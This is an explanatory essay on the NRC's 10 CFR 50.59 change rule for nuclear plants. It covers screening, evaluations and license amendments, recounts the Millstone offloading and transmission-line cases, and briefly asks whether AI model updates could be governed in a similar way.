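# Nuclear plant changes without prior approval (10 CFR 50.59), and whether AI model updates could be governed the same way

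## What a nuclear license fixes and what the plant's owner may change

Over the life of a nuclear power plant, its owner replaces worn valves, swaps old electronics for new, rewrites operating procedures and occasionally raises the plant's power. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, approves only some of these changes in advance, and the owner decides on the rest. The Code of Federal Regulations governs these decisions in *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), or "the change rule" for short. The rule dates from 1962 and took roughly its present form in 1999. A July 2026 proposal, described in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, would let owners use calculated risk figures in some of these decisions.

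### The license and the documents behind it

The company that runs a plant holds an operating license for it, and the regulations call that company the licensee. (A few newer reactors have a combined license, which covers construction as well as operation. The change rule applies to those too, and to reactors that have shut down for good.)

The example of a single valve shows how the paperwork fits together. Suppose a pipe leads out of the containment, the heavy building around the reactor, and a motor-driven valve on that pipe has to shut if an accident releases radioactive gas inside the building. The numbers below are made up but typical.

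The main license document is short. It names the company and the site, caps the reactor's power and sets some conditions. The valve is covered in the technical specifications, which are also part of the license and set the operating limits the control room must follow day to day. These might require the valve to work whenever the reactor is running and to be tested every three months. If the valve fails, they might give the operators four hours to seal the pipe some other way before having to start shutting the reactor down. The NRC keeps the official copy of the technical specifications, and the licensee cannot change any part of them without the agency's consent.

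Most of the detail is in the safety analysis report, which runs to many volumes. The licensee writes it, the NRC reviews it before granting the license, and the licensee must then keep it current. It describes the equipment, the accidents the designers planned for and the calculations showing that the plant can withstand them. For the valve, it might give a closing time of ten seconds and the heat and pressure the valve must withstand. It would also include a calculation of the radiation dose to people nearby if a large pipe broke and gas escaped for the ten seconds before the valve closed. The rule calls this calculation a "method of evaluation" and counts it as part of the plant's description, just like the valve.

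The design basis is narrower. It consists of the specific jobs each piece of equipment has to do and the values that bound its design. The valve's design basis includes closing within ten seconds against full accident pressure, but probably not the manufacturer's name, even if that appears in the report. A related term, design function, means whatever a piece of equipment must do for the safety analysis to hold.

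The documents differ in how firmly they bind the licensee. The NRC relied on both the four hours and the ten seconds when it licensed the plant. But the four hours is a technical specification, which only the NRC can change, while the licensee may be able to change the ten seconds on its own because that figure is in the safety analysis report.

### Three routes for a change

If the licensee wants 24 hours to seal the pipe instead of four, it needs a license amendment, even if the extra time would be harmless. An amendment is a formal change to the license that the NRC must approve first.

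Now say the valve wears out and the best replacement takes twelve seconds to close. The technical specifications don't change, but a slower valve lets out more gas, so the replacement could adversely affect a design function. The licensee therefore has to write a 50.59 evaluation, which compares the change with eight criteria about such things as whether an accident becomes more likely or more harmful and whether a new kind of accident becomes possible. If the recalculated dose goes up by no more than a minimal amount and the change meets none of the other criteria, the licensee can install the valve. It keeps the evaluation on file and sends the NRC a summary in a periodic report. If the change meets any of the eight criteria, the licensee has to apply for a license amendment.

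The third route is the shortest. Another manufacturer offers a valve that closes in the same ten seconds and survives the same heat and pressure. The licensee's engineers screen the change, which means they ask only whether it could adversely affect a design function or an analysis. They conclude it could not, and the work goes ahead without an evaluation.

The rule covers procedures as well as hardware. If the safety analysis report assumes that an operator closes a second valve by hand within ten minutes, a new procedure that takes fifteen minutes counts as a change. The rule also covers experiments that run equipment outside the conditions in the report. Some subjects, such as emergency plans, have their own more specific change rules, which take precedence under the Code of Federal Regulations.

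### What an amendment involves

The NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020) set out the process for the agency's staff. The licensee submits an application that includes its own analysis of whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration", a legal term. An amendment involves one if it would significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident already analyzed, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. An NRC project manager then brings in the relevant specialists to check whether the application is fit to review. This acceptance review generally takes 30 days.

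The agency must then publish notice of every amendment it issues or proposes to issue, as the Atomic Energy Act requires. It publishes these notices in batches, such as the NRC's *Monthly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* (2024). People normally have 30 days to comment and at least 60 days to request a hearing. The agency has to invite comments only on its proposed finding about significant hazards, but its staff routinely answer comments on any part of the application. They also contact an official from the state where the plant is located.

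A hearing is a trial-like proceeding before the agency's own judges. To get one, a person has to show a stake in the outcome and raise a specific dispute about the application. There is a right to a hearing before the amendment is issued only if the amendment involves a significant hazards consideration. If the NRC finds that it doesn't, the agency can issue the amendment and put it into effect while a hearing request is pending, then hold the hearing afterward. If delay would force a plant to shut down or cut its power, the agency may also issue such an amendment without advance notice, under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw.

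Meanwhile, the NRC's technical reviewers send the licensee written questions, review the answers and write a safety evaluation, which explains why the NRC finds the change acceptable. Agency lawyers usually check the package before the NRC issues the amendment.

Under its *Generic schedules*, in force since May 2025, the NRC aims to finish the safety evaluation within 12 months of accepting an ordinary application from an operating plant. The target is seven months for some standard changes to technical specifications and one month for emergencies and other urgent cases. The goals used to be looser. In 2020 the agency wanted 95 percent of its open licensing work to be less than a year old and all of it less than two years old.

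The NRC mostly meets the new target. Its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) covers 79 amendment reviews completed for operating reactors between April and June 2026, and only one took more than 12 months. That figure slightly overstates the agency's performance because it leaves out reviews still in progress. The number of open requests grew from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 nine months later. A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn probably explains part of the growth, because the agency completed only 41 reviews that quarter.

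The licensee pays for the reviewers' time as well as its own engineering. The NRC raised its hourly rate to $337 in June 2026, and fixed caps on review fees took effect that October. Review hours vary so much between a change of wording and an increase in reactor power that a typical price would mean little. At the upper end, the agency projected $5.0 million for the safety review of a license renewal at the two St. Lucie reactors in Florida, a far larger job than most amendments.

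The delay may well hurt a licensee more than the expense. Crews can do many jobs only while the reactor is down for refueling, which happens every 18 months to two years, and a change that misses one outage has to wait for the next. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that put the present rule into law, lets a licensee avoid some of this delay by installing new equipment before the amendment arrives, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. The licensee does so at its own risk, because it cannot use the equipment until the NRC agrees. If the NRC refuses, the licensee has to modify the equipment or go without the benefit.

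### Why the NRC leaves most changes to the licensee

The plainest reason for letting owners make some changes without approval is the number of changes. In the four quarters to June 2026, licensees of the 95 operating reactors submitted 456 amendment requests, just under five per reactor. The NRC's status report has no matching count of the changes that licensees made on their own authority. A plant has thousands of valves, pumps, breakers and procedures, so a rough guess would be hundreds of these changes per plant each year, most of them small.

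Even a cautious version of that guess would mean more requests than the NRC could handle. If each reactor sent in just 100 more changes a year, the agency would receive 9,500 extra requests, compared with the 355 amendment reviews it completed in those same four quarters. Reviewers would have to spend most of their time on replacement parts that work like the old ones, while the few changes that need close review waited in the same queue. Waiting also reduces safety, since the worn valve stays in the pipe until the approval comes.

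Allowing some changes without prior approval is also justified in principle, because the NRC licensed the plant based on its safety analysis report. If that analysis still holds after a change, the agency has in effect already settled what a new review would examine. According to the 1999 notice, the rule is intended to let licensees make changes that maintain acceptable levels of safety as documented in the report. The purpose of an evaluation is to identify changes that might disturb the basis for the license, so that the NRC can confirm they are safe before they are made.

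A change can need approval without being dangerous, but people in the industry used to confuse the two. Before 1999 the rule called a change that met its criteria an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the phrase because it blurred the line between deciding whether a change is safe and deciding who has to approve it. The twelve-second valve might need an amendment even if it is perfectly safe, and an expensive project that takes years might not need one.

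The obvious objection to the rule is that the licensee decides whether its own changes need approval. If its engineers conclude that a change meets none of the eight criteria, the company avoids a review of up to a year, the fees, the public notice and any chance of a hearing. It also need not tell anyone outside the plant until the change is in place. All the commercial pressure favors finding that no approval is needed, and even an honest engineer can feel it. To counter that pressure, the licensee must keep a written record, which NRC inspectors can later read and dispute. The rule therefore depends on the safety analysis report matching the real plant and on inspectors catching bad judgments in time.

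AI developers already decide for themselves which model updates need new safety work, without a rule like 50.59 to govern them. A model update is any change to a released AI system: new weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), further training, new standing instructions, new tools or altered safeguards. Could a regulator let developers keep making these decisions, but require them to apply written criteria, keep a record that an inspector can check, and seek approval before making any update that meets one of the criteria?

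## The safety analysis report as the baseline, and its failure at Millstone

An engineer applying the change rule must compare the changed plant with the plant described in the safety analysis report. The replacement valve that closes in twelve seconds needs an evaluation because the report gives ten. If the report gave fifteen, the same valve would count as an improvement. If the report gave fifteen only because somebody forgot to correct it after an earlier repair, the engineer could follow every step properly and still get the wrong answer.

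A change has to be compared with the safety analysis report because the rule covers changes to the plant "as described" in the report, and most of the rule's criteria concern accidents or equipment failures that the report already analyzes. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Dicus (1997), then an NRC commissioner, called the report the "fundamental safety document" for measuring changes.

Some plants got their licenses with a safety analysis report of a few volumes, while others submitted reports many times larger, according to Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, a staff paper for the commissioners. At least half of the plants then operating had applied before the NRC issued its standard format. The same modification could therefore fall under the rule at a newer plant but not at an older one whose report never mentioned the part.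 The NRC narrows this gap by looking at functions. If a report describes what a pump has to do but doesn't mention its bearings, the licensee must still check whether new bearings could affect the pump.

### Keeping the report current

A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.71(e), has required licensees since 1980 to update the report at least every two years. Each update must reflect changes to the plant and its procedures, the analyses behind any license amendments, and new safety analyses that the NRC has asked for. The updated report must be at least as detailed as the original.

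Even a diligent licensee's latest update is usually out of date. Suppose a crew installed the twelve-second valve last spring and the next update is due next year. An engineer who evaluates another change to the same pipe before then has to start from twelve seconds, although the NRC's copy still lists ten. The 1999 notice states explicitly that, for the purposes of the rule, the report includes revisions waiting for the next update.

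Deletions from the report are harder to deal with. In the 1990s the industry wanted licensees to be able to remove material they considered irrelevant to safety. The NRC's staff objected. Deleting a paragraph doesn't change the plant, so there is no change to evaluate against the criteria. But once the description is gone, the licensee might later alter the equipment with no description to compare it to. By 1999 the agency had softened its position and proposed to endorse an industry guide that let licensees remove information the regulations had never required.

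### The "unreviewed safety question"

Before the 1999 rewrite, a change to the plant needed approval if it involved an "unreviewed safety question", which it did in any of these cases:

- The probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction already evaluated in the report "may be increased".
- The change might create the possibility of a different type of accident or malfunction.
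- The change reduced the margin of safety "as defined in the basis for any technical specification".

The NRC's staff took the words "may be" literally. Thompson concluded that a change required approval if it caused any increase, however slight, or if there was doubt about whether it did. If engineers couldn't rule out that a new pump was slightly more likely to fail than the old one, the licensee had to apply for an amendment. The margin of safety test had a different problem. The technical specifications come with summaries of the reasons for them, known as bases, but only a few of these defined a margin.

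On paper, then, the old test was very strict. At Millstone, the licensee went through refueling after refueling without applying it.

### Fuel offloading at Millstone

Millstone Unit 1, in Waterford, Connecticut, began commercial operation at the end of 1970. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, also ran two newer reactors on the site. To refuel a reactor, workers shut it down and move used fuel into the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of cooled water. Used fuel gives off less heat over time after the reactor stops, so the longer workers wait to move it, the less heat the pool has to absorb.

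The safety analysis report covered two cases. In the normal case, the crew moved part of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's own cooling system could remove the heat. In the emergency case, the crew moved the whole core after 250 hours, and the shutdown cooling system, which ordinarily cools the reactor, had to help cool the pool.

According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), eleven of the twelve refuelings from the second to the thirteenth, between 1974 and 1991, departed from these assumptions. In ten of them, the crew started unloading the whole core before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those ten, before 150 hours. In the other, the crew started a partial offload too early. The crews used the shutdown cooling system to help cool the pool, but from 1980 to 1991 they had no written procedure for running it together with the pool's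 own cooling system. Nobody wrote an evaluation under the change rule or calculated at the time whether the shorter waits would put too much heat into the pool.

The company had a good opportunity to notice in 1988, when it asked for an amendment to store more fuel in the pool. Its engineers had to show that the pool could handle the heat, and they used the report's waiting times of 150 and 250 hours, although the crews were mostly starting sooner. According to the NRC, no one who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether those figures matched what the crews did. The NRC had some of the information too, because the company told agency staff that June that it routinely unloaded the full core.

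The issue came up again in June 1992, and in October 1993 the company reported to the NRC that the plant might have operated outside its design basis. The report described a hypothetical offload starting at 150 hours but left out the seven or more actual offloads that had started sooner than that. The NRC recorded a violation in April 1994 but did not formally cite the company. The agency later acknowledged that it would have taken more severe action if it had known the extent of the practice.

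George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, made the matter public in August 1995, when he and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC. Taylor (1996) told the commissioners in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* that the petitioners alleged the company had knowingly violated its license for about 20 years and had obtained earlier amendments with false statements. They also asked the NRC to reject the company's pending request to make full-core offloads a normal practice at Unit 1. The NRC held a public meeting near the plant on November 8, 1995, and granted the company's request the next day. Its staff had checked the heat calculations, the equipment and the new procedures and found the plan acceptable.

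So the company could probably have had permission years earlier if it had asked. The NRC also found that the early offloads had done no actual harm. The pool never exceeded its design temperature, because the two cooling systems together could always remove the heat. But in most of these refuelings the heat was more than the pool's own system was designed for, so safety depended on an arrangement that the company had neither analyzed nor written procedures for. The NRC encouraged routinely unloading the full core as a way to reduce risk during shutdowns, and it decided that the word "emergency" in the report did not commit the company to doing it rarely. The violation was starting too soon without an analysis, which the NRC attributed to "careless disregard" of its requirements.

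### The shutdown and the fine

Unit 1 had shut down on November 4, 1995, and never ran again. *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (Callan, 1997) described the shutdown as a planned refueling outage. In December the NRC required the company to explain under oath how it would make sure that the unit complied with its license, the change rule and its safety analysis report. Inspectors then found wider problems at the site, and all three reactors ended up out of service.

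An October 1996 order set conditions for restarting any Millstone unit (NRC, 1998). The company had to submit a plan for addressing safety issues raised by employees and protecting those employees from retaliation, and hire an independent third party to oversee the plan. Before Unit 3 could restart, an outside engineering firm also examined in detail the design and licensing documents for 15 of the unit's 88 most important systems. Unit 3 was running again by December 1998. *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999) shows that the NRC's staff were still making the case to the commissioners for restarting Unit 2 in April 1999. The company had closed Unit 1 for good in July 1998.

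The NRC fined the company $2.1 million in December 1997 for a broad set of violations, including failures to keep the plant as its license documents described it and to correct mismatches promptly. It did not fine the company separately for the early offloads. By the time the agency cited them in May 1999, the five-year limit had run out for three of the four violations. It chose not to impose a fine for the fourth, pointing to the long shutdown and the replacement of almost the entire management. Losing the output of three reactors for about two years must have cost the company far more than the fine.

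Northeast Utilities also investigated the causes. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) found that the safety analysis report contained errors and omissions, that the staff did not fully understand how the license documents fitted together, and that the plant's procedures would not have kept the safety analysis report accurate even if everyone had followed them precisely. The finding about procedures is the most worrying because it means more careful employees would not have been enough.

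Millstone shows that self-assessment fails when the safety analysis report no longer describes the plant. Stricter criteria would not have helped, because nobody applied the strict ones already in force. Closer inspection of the company's evaluations of its offloads would not have helped either, because the company had not done any. To find the problem, someone had to compare the report with what the crews were actually doing.

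### Outdated reports at other plants

For three months in early 1996, NRC inspectors at other plants around the country checked the relevant parts of the safety analysis report against the equipment and procedures they were inspecting. They found hundreds of discrepancies. A separate survey of refueling at every reactor site found that a few other plants might have departed from their reports, and that several had not updated their reports to include analyses they had already submitted to the NRC.

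Most of the discrepancies mattered little for safety, although several were serious enough for the agency to step up enforcement. The special inspections at Millstone and at Haddam Neck, another Connecticut plant, found significant problems. An outdated report is therefore weak evidence that a plant is dangerous. But it makes the licensee's judgments about later changes less reliable, and an inspector who relies on the same report may not notice the resulting errors.

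The NRC was partly to blame. It had imposed new requirements, such as the ability to cope with a station blackout, a loss of almost all electrical power. Licensees modified their plants to comply, but often did not add the new equipment and analyses to their reports. Later changes to that equipment could then fall outside the change rule. Neither the NRC nor the industry had read 50.71(e) as requiring these additions, according to Thompson, even though the regulation called for updates to include new analyses done at the NRC's request. The NRC did not systematically review the updates, and its staff generally did not review licensees' periodic summaries of changes.

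The NRC also had an earlier warning that safety analysis reports were incomplete. In 1991 the commissioners asked for volunteers to compile all the documents behind their licenses as a trial. No licensee came forward, so the staff audited 14 plants and judged their record-keeping acceptable. In 1992 the staff found that updates to the reports usually left out new design information, but they advised against requiring licensees to add everything because they thought the safety benefit was too small for the cost. The commissioners accepted that advice in 1994, about a year before Galatis filed his petition.

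Dicus wrote in 1997 that the NRC had "failed to implement" its own regulation, for reasons still unclear to her. She wanted to give licensees two update cycles to correct their reports before the NRC began penalizing them. The NRC asked each power plant licensee in writing why it believed its plant matched the design basis. It also budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 annual design inspections, with engineers from outside firms on the teams.

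### The dispute over NSAC-125

The Millstone case led the NRC to review the whole change rule, including a disagreement dating from 1989. That year the industry published NSAC-125, a guide to writing evaluations under the rule, and many licensees built their procedures around it. The NRC considered the guide generally sound but did not endorse it, because parts of it were looser than the rule.

One disagreement was about increases in probability. Under NSAC-125, engineers could disregard an increase that was too small or uncertain for them to conclude that the probability had really changed. The NRC's staff thought the words "may be increased" did not allow this.

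Suppose the report gives the consequences of an accident as a radiation dose of 5 units, the NRC accepted anything up to 25 when it licensed the plant, and a change would raise the dose to 6. Under NSAC-125, the licensee could go ahead because 6 is still well below 25, but the NRC staff thought it needed an amendment because 6 is more than 5.

The staff had a stronger argument than the wording of the rule. When the NRC licensed a plant, its reviewers usually calculated the doses themselves, using their own assumptions, and compared the results with the limit. They generally had not approved the licensee's calculation, so nobody had established that the plant would still be acceptable if the licensee's figure rose to 25.

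The industry also wanted to let an improvement in one system offset a slightly worse result in another. The staff insisted on judging changes separately unless one physically required the other. They also insisted on applying each criterion separately, so a licensee could not make up for a more likely accident by being better prepared to deal with it.

Thompson warned that licensees who followed the guide's advice on consequences could face enforcement action. But in the same paper, Thompson conceded that evaluations had improved since licensees adopted NSAC-125, and that the guide was highly likely to catch changes of any significance. Thompson also acknowledged that when the NRC licensed most plants, its reviewers had sorted events into broad classes of probability, such as frequent and infrequent, so a negligible increase could not have affected their decisions. In effect, the staff were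 defending the literal text of the rule while admitting that it was stricter than safety required.

Strict enforcement would also have required license amendments for many trivial changes. When the NRC published the staff's interpretation for comment in May 1997, many commenters strongly opposed it. The industry submitted a revised guide, NEI 96-07, that October, and the agency replied in January 1998 that parts of it were still unacceptable under the rule as written. By then the staff had concluded that the rule itself had to change.

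### What the 1999 rewrite changed

In its 1998 notice proposing the amendment, the NRC acknowledged that loosening the rule could let safety margins wear away without review, especially through the combined effect of several changes. It issued the final rule in October 1999, after receiving comments from 60 organizations and individuals, more than half of them utilities.

The main change replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". A licensee could now accept a small increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction or the consequences of either, and it no longer had to seek approval merely because an increase was possible. The NRC also replaced the margin of safety test with criteria on the barriers that hold in radioactivity and on methods of evaluation. It declined to let licensees settle these questions with calculated risk figures.

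According to the 1999 notice, strict readings of the old wording on probability had placed a significant burden on the industry "with no clear safety benefits". The NRC argued that small increases could not undermine its original decision to license a plant, because the safety analyses used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the dose limits were conservative, and reviewers had judged the likelihood of accidents only roughly. This argument is convincing for any single change but less so for a long series, because each accepted change goes into the updated report and becomes part of the baseline for the next.

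The commissioners had told their staff that "minimal" should mean something larger than "negligible", the threshold in NSAC-125, the industry's guide. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, admitted that no one could tell the two apart when an evaluation rested on engineering judgment instead of numbers. Dose increases are easier to judge because engineers can calculate them and compare them with the remaining margin. For probability, the rewritten rule therefore largely legalized what plants using NSAC-125 had been doing for ten years.

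The new threshold did not make the reports more accurate, and mismatches between plants and reports still turn up. The NRC calls an unevaluated mismatch a "de facto" change. Because the change has already happened, the licensee cannot get prior approval for it. The licensee can either restore the plant to match the report or propose revising the report to match the plant and evaluate that revision under the rule. If the revision meets any of the criteria, the NRC has to agree before the licensee can close the issue.

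A licensee could also avoid the choice by postponing the repair indefinitely. In 1997 the staff said that a licensee that passes up the first reasonable opportunity to fix a mismatch, such as a long enough outage, has in effect decided to keep the change and must evaluate it promptly. By that standard, Northeast Utilities made a de facto change at Millstone in 1974 and should have evaluated it before the next refueling.

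## Screening: deciding whether a change needs a written evaluation

In the 1999 rewrite, the NRC also defined a "change" as modifying, adding to or removing part of the plant or its procedures in a way that affects a design function, the way people or equipment perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will work as intended. Licensees use screening to filter out the many proposed alterations that don't meet this definition.

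Most licensees follow NEI 96-07, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, rewrote to fit the new rule. The institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) is the February 2000 draft. The NRC endorsed a later version that November, and its current endorsement is *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2021), known as Regulatory Guide 1.187. Neither guide is binding. The NRC also warns that the examples in NEI 96-07 are only illustrations, so a licensee must check that an example fits its plant before relying on it.

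By the time screening starts, the engineers have normally decided that the change is safe and prepared drawings, specifications and calculations to support it. The screener uses these documents to decide only whether someone needs to compare the change with the eight criteria.

### Does the change rule apply?

The screener first checks the technical specifications, because a change to those needs an amendment whatever the criteria would show.

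Next, a more specific regulation may take precedence over 50.59. Emergency plans, security plans, quality assurance programs, and the methods for analyzing accidents in which the reactor loses its cooling water all have their own change rules. Many plants also have a license condition that lets them alter their fire protection, as long as operators could still shut the reactor down safely in a fire. One project can fall under several rules. If a new wall affects both the fire plan and the ventilation of a pump room, the engineers have to apply the fire condition to the effect on the fire plan and 50.59 to the effect on ventilation.

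Ordinary maintenance is also exempt. A crew that takes a pump apart, replaces the seals and puts it back has not changed the plant, even though the pump was out of service during the work. A separate regulation, the maintenance rule, requires the licensee to assess and manage the risk of having equipment out of service. The NRC's guidance for its inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), suggests telling maintenance from a change by checking whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterward.

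Maintenance often involves temporary alterations, such as scaffolding, lead shielding or a wire that bypasses a switch. These are exempt too, unless the licensee expects them to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power, in which case it must apply the change rule before making them. Without this limit, a temporary bypass could stay for years without anyone comparing it with the safety analysis report. The change rule also applies if a crew starts a repair and then decides not to restore the equipment fully.

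Installing a modification also counts as maintenance, so the maintenance rule covers the risk during installation, while the change rule covers how the plant will run afterward.

### The screening questions

If the change rule applies, the screener asks four questions:

- Does the change adversely affect a design function?
- Does it adversely affect how people or equipment perform or control that function?
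- Does it adversely affect an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job?
- Is it a test or experiment that the report does not describe and that might take equipment outside its design limits or conflict with the safety analyses?

If every answer is no, the change "screens out" and can go ahead without an evaluation. A single yes means that it "screens in".

Most of the difficulty in screening is deciding whether a change is adverse. Under the NRC's inspection guidance, a change is adverse if it makes equipment less capable or less reliable, or if it takes the plant outside the existing safety analyses or the ranges given in the safety analysis report. Engineers have to write an evaluation unless they can conclude that the change has no adverse effect.

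Pietrangelo (2000), in *Industry Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide 1095*, proposed more detailed prompts for NEI 96-07 on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute. Screeners would ask whether a change removes a backup, adds steps to a task that operators must finish in time, or harms the other reactor on the site. He also wanted screeners to treat some changes as adverse automatically because they replace the way a function works, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one, or analog controls with digital ones.

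A change can also harm equipment that it doesn't touch. Suppose a licensee installs a computer cabinet in a room full of circuit breakers. The plant's safety analysis report describes the breakers but not the cabinet, and heat from the cabinet could make the breakers less reliable. An engineer who only searched the report for the word "cabinet" would miss this, and the NRC warned its inspectors about screenings done by word search. A licensee also can't skip an evaluation just because the equipment is outside the formal "safety-related" class.

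### Why the size of the effect has to wait

Screeners look only for adverse effects because nearly all the criteria concern things getting worse, such as a more likely accident or a larger release of radiation. A change that improves a design function or leaves it alone cannot meet those criteria. The one exception is a change to a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactivity. It always needs an evaluation, even if it makes the limit stricter, because one criterion covers any alteration of these limits.

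Pietrangelo gives the example of the dampers that seal the control room after an accident. If new dampers close faster, the operators' calculated radiation dose goes down. The licensee recalculates the dose and updates the report, but the change screens out. If the new dampers close more slowly and the dose goes up, the change screens in.

Many changes do some good and some harm. These screen in, meaning they need a written evaluation, and the engineers may focus on the harm in that evaluation. They cannot decide during screening that the good outweighs the harm.

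Screeners cannot dismiss a harmful effect because it is small. The evaluation exists to decide whether an increase is more than minimal, which often takes new calculations and debatable judgments. A screener who dismissed small adverse effects would be applying the eight criteria informally, without the written comparison that lets an inspector check the result. If the engineers have to rerun a safety analysis to show that the plant still meets its limits, the change is adverse, even if the new result looks good.

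### Two changes to a diesel generator

Pietrangelo also gave the example of a plant with diesel generators that run its emergency pumps if the grid fails. The analyses of emergency core cooling assume that a diesel starts within 12 seconds, and the diesel in question starts in 10. The licensee wants to fit a different starting relay, which would delay the start to 12 seconds.

In this example, the technical specifications don't need to change and no other rule applies. The new relay works differently from the old one, so the replacement isn't maintenance. The diesel's design function is to start within 12 seconds, and it will still do that. Nobody has to operate it differently, and the cooling analyses remain valid, so the change screens out.

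Now suppose the relay would delay the start to 13 seconds. The diesel would no longer meet the 12-second start time assumed in the analyses, so the change screens in. The engineers may already have new calculations showing that the core stays cool and that radiation doses stay within their limits. Those calculations might well justify making the change without NRC approval, but they belong in the written evaluation.

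The first relay makes the diesel a fifth slower, but the change screens out because the baseline is the figure in the safety analysis report, not the diesel's current performance. A licensee can therefore use up the gap between the two without writing an evaluation.

A change can screen out even if it involves important equipment. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests and Experiments"* (2016) describes a licensee that installed a flood outlet device, which affected equipment used to shut down the reactor safely. The licensee's staff concluded that the change did not need an evaluation, and NRC inspectors who later read the screening agreed.

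### The dispute over "design function"

The answers to the screening questions depend on which functions count as design functions. NRC staff and the industry argued about this in 2000, while the NRC was deciding whether to endorse NEI 96-07.

In April, the NRC's draft *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2000) proposed defining a design function very broadly, as whatever the report described a piece of equipment as doing, along with when and how. The staff reasoned that equipment that never appears in an accident analysis might still matter, because some of the criteria concern how accidents start and whether new kinds could occur. They asked the public for examples of functions that a licensee could safely leave out.

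Pietrangelo replied in June that the staff's definition would produce many evaluations of changes that clearly could not meet any of the criteria. He proposed counting only functions that the safety analyses rely on, plus any that support or could affect those functions. Suppose a report describes the boiler that heats the plant's offices, and the licensee wants a smaller one. The change would need an evaluation under the staff's definition, but under the industry's it would need one only if the boiler also did something like keep the pipes to an emergency pump from freezing.

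The two sides were closer on equipment that matters more. The turbine bypass system can send steam around the turbine and relieve a surge in pressure before the safety valves have to open. The staff thought the safety analyses implicitly relied on this system. Pietrangelo disagreed, saying the analyses rely on the valves. But he accepted that a harmful change to the bypass system should screen in, because it could affect functions the analyses do rely on.

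A second staff proposal would probably have made more difference. It would have required an evaluation whenever engineers needed an "engineering assessment" or a revised analysis to tell whether a change's effect was adverse. Pietrangelo objected that nearly every change rests on some engineering assessment, so hardly anything would screen out. He was right, although the staff had good reason to worry that screeners would settle hard questions informally. His own wording partly addressed that concern by treating a change as adverse if the licensee had to rerun the safety analyses to show that the plant still met its requirements.

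The institute revised its guide in response to the staff's points, and the commissioners approved the endorsement on November 14, 2000 (Vietti-Cook, 2000, *Staff Requirements*). The industry kept the principle that only adverse changes need an evaluation. In later inspection guidance, the NRC made clear that any doubt about an adverse effect counts in favor of writing an evaluation.

### How many changes stop at screening

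About 99 percent of screened changes need no written evaluation, based on estimates by the NRC's staff. In 2015 the staff estimated that licensees carried out about 475 screenings a year for each operating reactor, which led to about five evaluations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The staff also estimated that the eight evaluation criteria alone led to about one license amendment per site every ten years. Over a decade, a site with two reactors would therefore do about 9,500 screenings and 100 evaluations, and submit one amendment because of the criteria. Nearly all the amendment requests that the NRC receives must have other causes, such as changes to technical specifications.

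These figures are estimates, but they are so lopsided that even a large error would hardly matter. Licensees make most of their decisions under the rule at screening, the step with the least paperwork. This doesn't show that they are abusing the process, since most of the changes they screen out are small and probably deserve it. But while licensees must send the NRC summaries of their evaluations, the agency mostly learns about a bad screening only if an inspector happens to pick it from the files or something goes wrong.

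### A wrong screening at Millstone

Millstone had another problem in 2014, nearly two decades after the refueling scandal, while Units 2 and 3 were both operating. By then Dominion ran the plant, but Northeast Utilities, its former operator, still owned the transmission lines.

Four high-voltage lines connect the site to the grid. They carry away the reactors' output and supply the outside power that the plant needs for its safety equipment. When the NRC licensed Unit 3 in the 1980s, some of the lines shared towers, so one fault could disable two of them. If a third line was already out of service, the remaining line might not keep the site's outside power stable. The plant therefore had a system called severe line outage detection, which would automatically shut down Unit 3 if three lines were lost. The safety analysis reports for both reactors described it as part of how the plant met the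 NRC's requirements for electric power.

Northeast Utilities later moved each line to its own towers. It then wanted to remove the detection system, which might shut down Unit 3 by mistake, and Dominion agreed (Guzman, 2016, *Millstone Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3*). Dominion's engineers screened the removal, concluded it did not need an evaluation, and let it go ahead on December 20, 2012.

On May 25, 2014, the site lost two lines while another was out for maintenance. Both reactors shut down, and the site lost its remaining outside power and relied on its emergency supply. The NRC's *Millstone Power Station Units 2 and 3* (2015), a notice of violation, put the chance of core damage in such an event at around 1 in 100,000 for each reactor. The agency concluded that the removal had needed an evaluation and probably prior approval. It cited Dominion but did not fine it. The NRC's *Millstone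 2 4Q/2014 Plant Inspection Findings* (2014) adds that Dominion had not followed its own design change procedure, which required its engineers to consider how the new arrangement could fail.

Dominion did not contest the violation. In its reply to the NRC, which the blogger steamshovel2002 (2014) reposted in *Millstone*, the company blamed its screeners' lack of skill and inadequate continuing training. It retrained most of them and barred the others from screening until they had taken the course. It also reviewed the design changes still planned for 2014 and found no other wrong screenings.

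Poor training is probably only part of the explanation. Dominion also admitted that its staff had treated the towers and the detection system as one project to make the grid more reliable. Separating the lines did make it more reliable, but removing the system took away a protection that the reports relied on, and the screeners overlooked that loss because of the improvement in reliability. Unlike the refueling crews of the 1970s and 1980s, they had a report that described the equipment correctly, and they completed the first step of the process.

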